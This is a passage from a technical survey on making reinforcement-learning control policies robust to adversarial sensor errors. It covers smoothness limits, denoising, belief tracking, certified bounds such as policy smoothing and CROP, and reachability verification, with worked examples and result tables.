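A network can also be designed to limit how strongly it reacts to input changes. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch a small change by no more than the matrix's largest singular value. Common activation functions, such as ReLU, don't stretch it further. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. If three layers each stretch a change by up to 4, the limit is 64. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value during training makes the limit 1, and multiplying the network's output by M can then set any limit M.

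A misreading of size ε then moves the action by at most Mε, whatever method an attacker uses. When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the same limit on the Q-values means the choice can't change if the best action's Q-value is more than 2Mε above the next best. But ε is normally measured in the ℓ2 norm here, while most attacks are limited in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing each of Ant's 111 readings by 0.15 makes an ℓ2 change of 1.58, while changing each of Hopper's 11 readings by 0.075 makes one of 0.25. The same M therefore gives much weaker protection to a robot with many sensors.

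### Can smoothness alone secure a loop?

Smoothing a policy makes it react less to misreadings, but also makes it correct real displacements less. In the one-variable loop x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), halving the gain from 0.3 to 0.15 doubles the worst-case displacement from 1.5ε to 3ε, and a built-in limit of M = 0.05 on the gain would rule out every value that stabilises the loop. Smoothing does help a policy that overreacts, such as the one with a gain of 2.0.

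Experiments with Hopper support the same conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight κ of the smoothness penalty to 1.0, the clean return fell to 1,436, and no weight they tried matched ATLA under attack.

Smoothness comes closest to being enough when the same action is right for every reading within the perturbation budget, as in Pong at a budget of 1/255. When the right action differs between those readings, the policy needs either a safer route or more evidence about its true state.

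### Cleaning up the image with past frames

Earlier observations are one source of such evidence. Two recent defences reconstruct the true frame from the latest reading and the frames before it. Both use diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy images into realistic ones. DMBP adds this step to an existing policy at run time, while DP-DQN combines it with a policy trained for the worst case.

This works well against noise-like perturbations. In tests by Sun and colleagues, DP-DQN scored between 29.0 and 30.8 in Freeway under three standard attacks, with budgets of either 1/255 or 15/255. But the SHIFT attack produces realistic images of a different situation, so there is no noise to remove. The table gives average returns over ten runs when SHIFT attacks at every step. The first number in each cell is for SHIFT-O, which builds each false frame from the true history, and the second is for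 SHIFT-I, which continues an imaginary history. CAR-DQN is Li and colleagues' method for reducing the largest errors in the Q-values.

| Policy | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 34.1 | 75 | 40.3 |
| DQN | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 / 20.2 | −300 / −310 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 / 15.0 | −335 / −336 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
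| DP-DQN | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 / 19.2 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

In Pong, every policy lost almost every point, except that DMBP averaged −14 under SHIFT-O.

SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN helped only in Freeway, and all three did worse than undefended DQN in AirSim. They train a policy to keep its action when the image changes slightly, which doesn't help when the pedestrians have disappeared from the image. Even the Freeway scores may overstate their resistance, because the game gives points for crossing a road, and a policy that kept walking regardless of its input would also earn some.

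The defences that use past frames did better against SHIFT-O in all three tasks, probably because objects that suddenly disappear don't fit the earlier frames. They lost most of that advantage against SHIFT-I, and DP-DQN scored below undefended DQN in Freeway. The past frames it used to correct the image were also false. SHIFT exceeds the usual limits on pixel changes, so these results don't invalidate the scores against small noise.

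### Tracking every state that fits the readings

Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning keeps a belief, the set of all states that fit the readings and actions so far, instead of a single estimate of the true state.

Suppose a robot is in cell 3 of a seven-cell corridor, and its sensor may be wrong by one cell. At the start, its controller can't rule out any of the seven cells. The robot then moves one cell to the right.

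| Readings | Possible cells after the first reading | After the move | After the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 3, then 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Constant offset: 4, then 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Changing error: 4, then 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

The changing error reveals the robot's position because only cell 4 fits both readings. A constant offset, like accurate readings, fits the robot's movement, so the belief doesn't shrink until something else, such as a wall, rules out a cell.

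The policy then applies a maximin rule. It scores each action by its lowest Q-value over the states still possible and takes the action with the highest score. If the robot could be in cell 3 or 4, and moving right has a Q-value of 8 from cell 3 but −10 from cell 4, moving right scores −10. Moving left has a Q-value of 5 from cell 3 and 4 from cell 4, so it scores 4 and the robot moves left.

### Which part provides the protection?

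The original method uses worst-case reasoning both to compute the Q-function's training targets and to choose actions. In November 2026 Venkatesh and colleagues separated these two uses. They trained one Q-function with worst-case targets and another with ordinary targets, both on data collected under attack with the maximin rule. They then tested each with the maximin rule and with the ordinary rule, which picks the action with the highest Q-value for the reading.

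The main test was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of −1 per step, +10 for reaching the gold and −10 for hitting the bomb. The attacker could shift the reading by one cell, and episodes stopped after 1,000 steps. The figures are averages over 500 training runs. "Worst" is the lowest return in each run across 21 learned attackers and the no-attack case.

| Learning target | Rule when running | No attack | Worst |
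|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Maximin | −687 | −744 |
| Worst-case | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Ordinary | Maximin | −732 | −848 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7.5 | −950 |
| Standard Q-learning | Ordinary | 7.4 | −969 |

Most of the protection came from applying the maximin rule at run time. The rule raised the worst return in 90% of runs with the Q-function trained on worst-case targets, and in 76% with the other Q-function. When both Q-functions were used with the rule, training on worst-case targets helped in 65% of runs.

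On this grid, however, the protection is hardly worth having. Without an attacker, the fully defended policy scored −687, about as bad as standard Q-learning's −612 against attackers trained to exploit that standard policy. About 70% of the defended policy's attack-free episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs, no attack lowered the return below its attack-free level. The corridor example suggests why. Accurate readings left the policy with 3.6 possible cells on average, compared with 2.5 under attack, and some of those cells were often next to the bomb.

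Results on two further tasks are more encouraging. On a continuous version of the grid, with an error of up to half a step, the full method scored 3.7 without an attack and 2.0 under an attacker that searched for the most harmful reading. Standard Q-learning fell from 4.1 to −20.8. In a five-run comparison under this attack, replacing the ordinary rule with maximin raised the score by 16 to 19 points, while the worst-case targets added no measurable gain. The maximin rule without a belief scored −26, worse than no defence, so caution helped only because the belief narrowed the possibilities over time.

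In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the full method scored the maximum of 500 without an attack and 459 under a random search for harmful readings. The same search cut standard Q-learning to 300. Adding the belief and the maximin rule to the standard network, without further training, gave 500 both with and without the attack. These results come from five training runs with an error limit of 0.05. In a smaller test where only the pole readings were false, the average worst score was 140 at an error limit of 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

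Both continuous experiments used the exact equations of motion to update the belief. If the model were inaccurate, the belief could exclude the true state, and the rule would then protect against the wrong possibilities.

### Errors linked across time

Most of the attackers above can reverse an error from one step to the next, which a bent camera bracket can't do. A time-linked attack limits the change between consecutive perturbations as well as the size of each one. This extra limit can't strengthen the strongest attack, because the SA-MDP adversary could already choose the same sequence. But a time-linked attack may still defeat a defence that copes mainly with jumpy errors, or one that, like the belief in the corridor, gets most of its information from inconsistent readings. In Sun and colleagues' Freeway tests, DP-DQN scored 28.5 under a time-linked version of PA-AD and 29.0 under the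 ordinary version, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Xu and colleagues (February 2026) studied such attacks in constrained tasks, where a policy has to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, their attacker must satisfy

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ bₜ, with bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖,

where α is between 0 and 1. The limit bₜ never shrinks. Two perturbations of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so an attacker who uses the full budget outgrows the limit within about 2/α steps. At α = 0.1 that is 20 steps, after which the errors can jump around freely again. The definition is therefore a poor model of a lasting fault.

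The TCRL defence trains a network to estimate the worst-case safety cost and keeps that estimate below the threshold. The printed loss for this network takes a minimum over the possible actions where the definition takes a maximum, presumably by mistake, since a minimum would estimate the mildest attack. Two further constraints prevent strong correlation between rewards over time and abrupt changes in how much they vary. These constraints are meant to make rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

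The table gives safety costs for a simulated ball and car that either circle a hazard or run between two boundaries. The first three columns of figures are for the time-linked attack, and the last is for an attack that independently picks the reading with the highest expected cost at each step.

| Task | No defence | Trained against a cost-raising attacker | TCRL | TCRL, unlinked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
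| Ball, circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball, run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Car, run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the time-linked attack in every task, though by very little in the two car tasks. But its cost was three to four times as high under the unlinked attack, so the time-linked attack was not the "worst case" for this policy. TCRL also earned more reward under the time-linked attack than under no attack (900 instead of 760 in the last task, for instance), even though the attack was meant to lower reward.

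The cost estimate seems to account for most of the safety. In the ball's running task, removing the estimate raised the cost from 1.6 to 27.6. Removing the two reward constraints raised it only to 2.7, and in two of the other tasks the cost fell to zero, although the policy earned less reward.

### The price in ordinary return

Defences differ as much in what they cost on a normal day as in how well they resist attacks. For the simulated robots, the clean return as a share of ordinary PPO's was:

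| Defence | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 117% | 100% | 51% | 75% |
| ATLA, with memory and penalty | 104% | 86% | 87% | 94% |
| PA-ATLA | 109% | 93% | 88% | 96% |

In HalfCheetah, SA-PPO and ATLA had similar returns under PA-AD (2,512 and 2,576), but SA-PPO reduced the clean return by nearly half and ATLA by only 13%. TCRL reduced the clean reward by between 7% and 17% in its four tasks. Belief tracking also made each decision take 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long in CartPole, though a CartPole decision still took only about a millisecond.

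Whether a defence is worth the return it loses on clean episodes depends on how often harmful errors occur. Suppose that each episode is either clean or under the most damaging attack tested. PA-ATLA then has the higher average return once about 4% of episodes are attacked in Ant, or about 16% in HalfCheetah. For the belief-tracking policy, the break-even point is about 2% on the continuous grid but about 76% on the 5 × 5 grid.

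## What can a certificate promise for one step and for an episode?

Scores under attack depend on which attacks researchers tried. For example, the scores of SA-PPO and ATLA fell under PA-AD. A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget, including those produced by attacks nobody has thought of yet. The simplest certificates cover one decision at a time.

### Pushing bounds through a network

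Suppose each sensor reading may be wrong by up to ε, so the true readings lie in a box around the observed ones. A per-step certificate needs limits on what the network could output anywhere in that box. Finding the exact limits is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses convex relaxation, which gives looser limits but is quick to compute.

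The calculation goes layer by layer. The limits on the readings give a lowest value l and a highest value u for the input to each unit. If both are positive, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs 0. If the range includes zero, two parallel lines enclose the output:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

With l = −1 and u = 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1), and each can be wrong by up to 0.75. Combining the lines from all the layers gives a linear function of the readings, w·s + c, that never exceeds the network's output anywhere in the box. Its lowest value there is

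w·ŝ + c − Σ |wᵢ|εᵢ,

where ŝ is the observed reading. Each sensor has its own limit εᵢ, so an angle and a speed can have different error sizes. Larger boxes make more units straddle zero, which loosens the bound.

Zhang and colleagues used bounds of this kind to check whether a DQN policy would choose the same action for every reading in the box. Their action certification rate is the share of steps that pass. A step that fails may still be safe, because the bounds may be too loose to prove it.

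### Acting when the check fails

A robot must still act at a step that fails the check. CARRL, a method from Everett and colleagues, applies the maximin rule to a trained Q-network, scoring each action by the guaranteed lower bound on its Q-value over the whole box.

Suppose going straight has a Q-value between 3 and 10, depending on the true state, and a detour has one between 5 and 6. CARRL takes the detour and certifies how far this choice can be from the best one. The certificate is the highest upper bound among all actions minus the lower bound of the chosen action, which here is 10 − 5 = 5.

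In principle, these certificates add up to a bound for an episode. The return lost to false readings is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) along the perturbed run, and if the network's Q-values were exactly optimal, no term could exceed its certificate. But a certificate of 5 at every step allows a loss of 500 over 100 undiscounted steps, which may be more than the episode's total return. The Q-values are also only the network's estimates. Everett and colleagues assume that training has converged to the optimal values, so the certificate covers sensing errors but not errors in the learned Q-values.

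In CartPole, an attack with a limit of 0.075 cut an ordinary DQN policy's score from 200 to 105, and CARRL with a limit of 0.1 restored it to 200. In a simulation of a robot avoiding another moving agent, CARRL limits up to about 0.1 raised the reward under attack, but the reward dropped sharply above about 0.2. With a limit of 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. In Pong, where the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels, CARRL did best when its limit roughly matched the attacker's.

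These returns were measured in tests, and the attacks in the first two tasks were designed only to cause the worst action at each step. CARRL also processes each reading separately and does not use a belief, which the maximin rule needed on the continuous grid of Venkatesh and colleagues.

### From certified steps to certified episodes

In a deterministic environment, if every step of a clean episode passes the action check, the whole episode is safe from the perturbations. The first action can't change, so the second state is the same as before, so the second action can't change, and so on to the end.

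This argument fails at the first uncertified step. If 99% of steps pass and failures are independent, the chance that all 100 steps of an episode pass is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If 98% pass, the chance is about 13%. The attacker might be able to change the action at any uncertified step, and each change leads to states that the clean episode never visited. With m actions and n uncertified steps on each path, there are up to mⁿ possible runs. Pong has six actions, so ten uncertified steps allow up to about 60 million action sequences, or 59,049 if we count only the three actions that have different effects.

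The failures are unlikely to be independent. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured how large a perturbation a policy could withstand at each step of a Pong game. The limit was low while the ball flew toward the opponent and rose as it came back. It was highest when every movement of the paddle mattered, and fell again once the ball had left the screen. Uncertified steps therefore cluster where a wrong action does little harm, and simply counting them can make a policy look more fragile than it is.

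### Searching the branches

CROP starts with a per-step certificate that doesn't require access to the network's internals. At each step it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation 10,000 times, averages the Q-values, and takes the action with the highest average. This is a form of randomized smoothing. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

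r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With q₁ = 0.6, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.013. Raising σ multiplies r if the gap between the Q-values stays the same, but more noise usually narrows that gap.

The same formula gives a radius for the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on, and therefore a list of the actions that an attacker with budget ε could cause. CROP's local search starts from one initial state, follows every action on that state's list to the next state, and repeats this until the episode ends. The lowest return on any branch is a lower bound on the return for the whole episode. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and adds the new branches. If no reward is negative, it can abandon a branch as soon as the reward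 accumulated on it reaches the lowest return found so far.

Wu and colleagues ran the search for 200 steps on Atari games but only 10 on CartPole and on a simulated highway. The search took between a few hours and five days, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially. In Freeway, they tested a policy trained with RadialRL, a method that trains against worst-case losses. A perturbation budget of ε = 1.2 is nearly twice the ℓ2 change from moving every pixel of a typical Atari input by one brightness step. At that budget, they could guarantee 2 points with σ = 0.75 but only 1 with σ = 1.0. In Pong, they could prove a return above zero only for small perturbations and low noise.

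When the search finishes, its lower bound on the return can be exact. Over a wide range of perturbation budgets, an ordinary gradient attack reduced the return to the certified value.

The search's statistical guarantee is weaker than it needs to be. Each radius is estimated from a sample and has a probability α of being wrong, so the confidence in the whole search is only (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the number of states at which the attacker can act. Wu and colleagues expect N to be small in practice, but their definition lets the attacker perturb every step, which makes N at least 200 for a 200-step run. With their α of 0.05, the guaranteed confidence is then about 0.004%. The bounds are probably far more reliable than that, because the sampling margins are conservative. Making α 10,000 times smaller would raise the guaranteed confidence to 95% for up to 10,000 states, while only doubling the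 margin of error on the Q-values.

### Smoothing the whole episode

CROP's other method avoids the branches by treating the episode as one long input. The policy adds a single draw of noise to each observation, and Wu and colleagues record the return of 10,000 such noisy episodes. If an attacker adds up to ε at each of H steps, the perturbation to the whole sequence has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√H. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is then at least the p′-th percentile without one, where

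p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For a 500-step episode and a budget ε of 0.1σ, p′ for the median is 1.3%. This guarantees that at least half of attacked episodes score no lower than the 1.3rd percentile of clean episodes. At larger budgets, p′ soon becomes too small to estimate. With 10,000 episodes, the median bound stops being usable at an ε of about 0.15σ.

In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost all the policies. Even at 0.03, the largest ℓ2 change that this method can certify for the median is about 0.005 per step. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 produces an ℓ2 change about 70 times larger.

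The proof requires the noise for the whole episode to be known beforehand. Wu and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't cover an attacker who reacts to what has happened so far.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the classifier proof

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap. Their smoothed policy is the one just described, with a fresh draw of noise at every step:

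π̄(o) = π(o + δ), where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode, with √(Σ‖εₜ‖²) ≤ B, and can divide it among the steps in any way. Each perturbation may depend on all earlier states, actions, observations and noise.

For an image classifier, the proof compares two Gaussian distributions of noisy images that are identical except that the attack shifts one by a distance B. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies which outcome with probability p under the unshifted distribution is least likely under the shifted one. That outcome occurs when the noise along the direction of the shift stays below a threshold, and its probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

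In an episode, the policy's first action can reveal something about the noise it drew. Suppose the attacker uses this to perturb the second reading only if the first noise value was positive. This shifts only half of the pairs of noisy readings. The classifier proof doesn't apply because it requires every pair to shift by the same amount.

### Moving the whole budget to the first step

Kumar and colleagues proved that the attacker's ability to react makes no difference to the worst case. They first removed randomness from the attacker, since choosing perturbations at random does no more damage than always making the most harmful choice. This left only attackers whose perturbation is determined by the history. They could also assume that the attacker uses the whole budget, because a larger shift at the end can only lower the worst-case probability.

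By the earlier of the last two steps at which the attacker acts, the history has fixed how much budget is left. The noise still to come is equally likely in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends on the total length of the remaining perturbation, not its direction. The attacker can therefore use all the remaining budget at the earlier step, on a single number in the reading, without changing the worst case. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first step, where the attacker has nothing to react to yet, so the problem becomes the same as the classifier's.

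If a noisy but unattacked episode succeeds with probability p, an attacked one therefore succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

"Success" can be any event that either happens or doesn't, such as winning a round or scoring more than 100. Applying the formula to every possible score gives a bound on the average return. The proof concerns only the final outcome, so individual actions may change. Setting B = ε√H in the theorem gives exactly CROP's percentile formula, so CROP's bound also holds against adaptive attackers.

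An attack that uses the whole perturbation budget at the first step is useful for calculating the worst case over all tasks. For a particular policy in a particular task, another attack will usually do more damage.

### How the guarantee shrinks with time

Suppose a policy succeeds in 99% of episodes with noise of σ = 0.2, and every reading may be wrong by up to ε = 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm. Covering T steps then requires a budget of B = ε√T.

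| Steps | B | B/σ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 3.54 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 7.91 | 0.00000001 |

The guarantee falls below one half after about 87 steps, partly because an episode budget covers more attackers than a per-step limit does. At 200 steps, the budget B also allows a single perturbation of 0.71, about 14 times the most the sensor could produce in one step.

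A better test record helps only a little. If all 10,000 test episodes succeeded, the tester could be 95% confident that p was at least 0.9997. That would raise the guarantee at 200 steps from 0.11 to 0.46.

More noise strengthens the guarantee, and an episode four times as long needs only twice the noise for the same guarantee. But the policy has to work with that noise. In Freeway, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary DQN policies lost performance quickly as σ rose, and the best σ for them was about 0.1. SA-DQN and RadialRL policies lost no performance at σ = 4.0. Those tests averaged the Q-values over many noise draws at each step, which is easier than acting on a single draw. A policy's noise tolerance depends on the task as well as on its training. In Pong, even the policies trained for robustness needed far less noise.

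### What the experiments certified

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks, with 10,000 noisy episodes for each certificate:

- CartPole, for up to 200 steps
- a single round of Pong, which typically takes around 100 steps
- Freeway, for 250 steps
- Mountain Car, in which a car has up to 999 steps to climb a hill

One evaluation added randomness to its Atari games so that a policy couldn't win by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. CROP's search requires a deterministic environment, so its Atari results don't rule out policies that are robust only because they ignore the screen.

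The clearest successes among the four environments were CartPole and single-round Pong, where the return that Kumar and colleagues could guarantee for the smoothed policy was higher than the return an undefended policy earned under attack. The attacker used its perturbation budget only on steps where it could lower the Q-value by more than a set amount.

For CartPole, they estimated the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately and divided the 5% error allowance among the estimates. The whole certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence, unlike the one from CROP's search.

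Attacks on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificates allowed. The certificates may be loose, or the attacks may have been poor. A smoothed policy is hard to attack because it acts on one random draw, so a perturbation that would change its average choice may not change the action it takes.

In a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the certificates became so weak that the undefended policy did better under the tested attack than the smoothed policy was guaranteed to do. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their certificates do not scale with the length of the game.

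### A bound that is tight and still pessimistic

The bound is tight, meaning no better one can follow from p, B and σ alone. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a game that lasts one step. The policy takes the right action if the first number in its noisy reading is below a threshold, which they set so that this happens with probability p. An attacker who raises that number by B lowers the probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). Since the theorem must also hold for this game, it can't guarantee a higher probability.

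In Pong, unlike in that game, only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over when a round ends, so an attack in one round has little effect on the next. But the theorem has to cover cases where one perturbation ruins every later round.

A calculation shows how much that weakens the guarantee. Suppose a game has 25 rounds, the policy wins each with probability 0.99 under noise, and B/σ = 2.5 for the whole game. The general theorem guarantees only a 0.43 probability of winning each round, because the attacker might use the entire budget against it. But if the rounds are independent, the attacker has to divide the budget among them. An even split leaves B/σ = 0.5 per round and a winning probability of 0.966. Even if the attacker picks the most harmful division in advance, the average winning probability over the game stays above 0.96.

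Loops that correct their errors leave even more room for improvement. In the one-variable loop with a gain of k = 0.3, errors of up to 0.05 in the readings never push the state more than 0.075 from its target, however long the episode. The smoothing bound doesn't account for this recovery and shrinks toward zero as the episode gets longer. The smoothing noise would also do more harm than the attack, since σ = 0.2 makes the state vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Guarantees that use a model of the dynamics can account for the recovery directly.

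### Using the whole distribution of returns

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) replace the score-by-score calculation with a single optimisation problem. They measure how far an attack can move the distribution of noisy episodes with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions. They then look for the lowest average return that any distribution within that distance could have. The original problem has infinitely many unknowns, but an equivalent version has only two, and a computer can solve it from a sample of returns.

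Total variation distance is a simple member of the family. An attack with budget B can move the distribution by at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1 in this distance, so it can lower the average return by at most that fraction of the range of possible returns. At B = σ this is 38%. For a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, the earlier formula limits the drop to about 8 percentage points at the same budget, so the choice of divergence strongly affects how tight the bound is.

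The approach also works for ℓ1 budgets and for attackers who change a limited number of actions. Mu and colleagues report that it needs less computation than earlier methods and certifies higher returns for ℓ2 perturbations. However, if the distribution of noisy returns were known exactly, no bound based on that distribution could improve on the one from Kumar and colleagues, because a version of their one-step game in which the return falls steadily as the first number rises would attain it. ReCePS can therefore certify higher returns only by using a limited number of test episodes better or by avoiding coarse score thresholds.

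### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, a paper from September, extend ReCePS to the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the return and β is negative. The more negative β is, the more bad outcomes count. Suppose one policy always earns 8, while another earns 10 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. The second has the higher average, 9, but at β = −0.6 its utility is only 3.8, compared with 8 for the first.

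Li and colleagues tested Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine that wears out and needs repairs. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary average return. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the policy had become too cautious. In the repair task, a risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier. Li and colleagues argue that a misreading is then less likely to change the decision.

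The gains at large budgets may simply reflect fewer disastrous episodes rather than a policy that copes better with false readings. In Lunar Lander the noise was σ = 0.05 and the budgets ranged up to 1. Even at a budget of 0.2, the total variation bound allows an attack to replace 95% of the distribution. At budgets this large, a certificate depends almost entirely on the lowest returns that occur under noise, which risk-averse training is meant to raise.

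The proof also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first state. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that the first error affects everything afterwards, but real sensors can fail at any step. Kumar and colleagues instead proved that the worst case is an attack on the first state alone. With Gaussian noise, the same reasoning should extend to these certificates, because an attacker who uses the full ℓ2 budget produces the same divergence however they spread it over the episode.

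### Comparing the promises

| Method | Budget | What it certifies | Main assumptions | Longest horizon tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action check for SA-DQN | Per step | The action stays the same | Access to the network's weights, a short list of actions | One step |
| CARRL | Per step | How far the chosen action's Q-value is from the best | The network's Q-values are optimal, a short list of actions | One step |
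| CROP, certified radius | Per step | The action stays the same | A short list of actions | One step |
| CROP, local search | Per step | Lowest return from one starting state | A deterministic environment that the search can return to earlier states | 200 steps on Atari, 10 on CartPole and Highway |
| CROP, global smoothing | Per step | Average or percentile of return | The attacker doesn't adapt (unnecessary for the percentile bound, given the later theorem) | 500 steps |
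| Policy smoothing | Per episode | Probability of any outcome, average return | Gaussian noise at every step | 999 steps, but no useful bound for a full game of Pong |
| ReCePS | Per episode | Average return | Whole budget at the first step | Finite episodes |
| Risk-averse certificates | Per episode | Exponential utility of return | Only the first state is perturbed | Finite episodes, length not stated |

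To compare the rows, the budgets need a common unit. A limit of ε on each of d readings in the ℓ∞ norm allows an ℓ2 change of ε√d per step, and therefore requires an episode budget of

B = ε√(dT).

In the other direction, a certificate for B covers every attacker who stays within B/√(dT) on each reading at each step.

For Hopper, the usual limit of 0.075 on 11 readings over 1,000 steps gives B = 7.9. Suppose the smoothed policy stayed upright in 99% of noisy episodes. σ would have to be 3.4 to guarantee even a 50% chance of staying upright under attack. Because the readings are normalised, the noise would then be more than three times as large as the signal, and the robot could hardly hop.

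## Can a model of the dynamics prove the whole trajectory safe?

An engineer who has equations for a machine's motion can account for how it recovers from mistakes, which smoothing certificates leave out. The usual method is to calculate every state the closed loop could occupy at a given time, called the reachable set, and check whether it contains any unsafe states.

### One step at a time

Take the loop x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.3(x(t) + δ(t)) again. Suppose that it starts anywhere between −1 and 1, that the sensor error δ is at most ε = 0.1, and that any state beyond ±2 is unsafe. The first step of the analysis goes as follows:

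1. The starting states run from −1 to 1.
2. The sensor readings therefore run from −1.1 to 1.1.
3. The policy multiplies the reading by −0.3, so its actions run from −0.33 to 0.33.
4. Without the action, the next state would lie between −1.1 and 1.1. Adding the action gives −1.43 to 1.43.
5. This interval doesn't overlap with the unsafe states, so the first step is safe.

The second step starts from the new interval. The result holds for constant, alternating and adversarial errors because the calculation depends only on their size.

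But the second step gives an interval of ±2.03, which overlaps the unsafe states, so the proof fails even though the real loop never leaves ±1.

### How the calculation compounds its own errors

To reach 1.43, the state would have to be at 1 while the policy pushed it outward by 0.33. The policy pushes that hard only if the sensor reads −1.1, an error of 2.1. The calculation allows this impossible combination because it treats the two appearances of x in the equation as independent.

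If the interval has width w, this mistake makes the next width 1.4w + 0.6ε. Combining the two terms first, as 1.1x − 0.3x = 0.8x, gives 0.8w + 0.6ε. Starting from a single known state, the widths are:

| Steps | Treated as independent | Dependence tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6ε | 0.6ε |
| 5 | 6.6ε | 2.0ε |
| 10 | 42ε | 2.7ε |
| 20 | 1,250ε | 3.0ε |

When the analysis tracks the dependence, the width settles at 3ε, the exact answer (1.5ε on each side). Otherwise, the width grows without limit, even though the loop is stable.

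With several state variables, the shape of the set makes the bound looser still. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step without growing. After one step, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. If each step starts from the previous box, after ten steps the sides are 32 times as long as they need to be. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

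### Straight lines and smaller pieces

A neural network has no single gain to subtract from 1.1, but linear relaxation gives an approximate one. Suppose that for every reading y in some range, the network's action lies between −0.3y − 0.02 and −0.3y + 0.02. Substituting y = x + δ lets the two x terms combine again, so the next state is within 0.3ε + 0.02 of 0.8x. The network's departure from a straight line has the same effect as a small additional sensor error, and the width now settles at 3ε + 0.2.

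The lines hold only over a limited range, and a wider range usually needs a wider gap between them. A ReLU unit whose input runs from −1 to 3 needs lines 0.75 apart. Splitting the range at 1 reduces the gap to 0.5 in the lower half and to zero in the upper half, where the unit passes its input on unchanged. Verification software therefore splits the starting set, follows each piece separately and combines the results. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables, since halving a box in each of 12 dimensions produces 4,096 pieces.

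How tight the bounds are also depends on which set the software splits. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from a dangerous region to the states that lead to it. Splitting the candidate states at each step tightened the bounds for that step. But for the steps between those states and the dangerous region, the calculation still used linear bounds that had to hold over a whole set, which left an error that splitting the candidate states further couldn't remove. Splitting the dangerous region as well cut the error almost tenfold for the same computing time.

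Newer tools also try to preserve the dependence from one step to the next. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a fast calculation by default and a tighter "symbolic" one as a refinement. The symbolic version bounds each state by linear functions of the starting state and all the errors so far, instead of starting again from a box at each step. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes a related option, one-shot reachability, which computes the set of states after K steps directly from the starting set.

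### Early results with measurement noise

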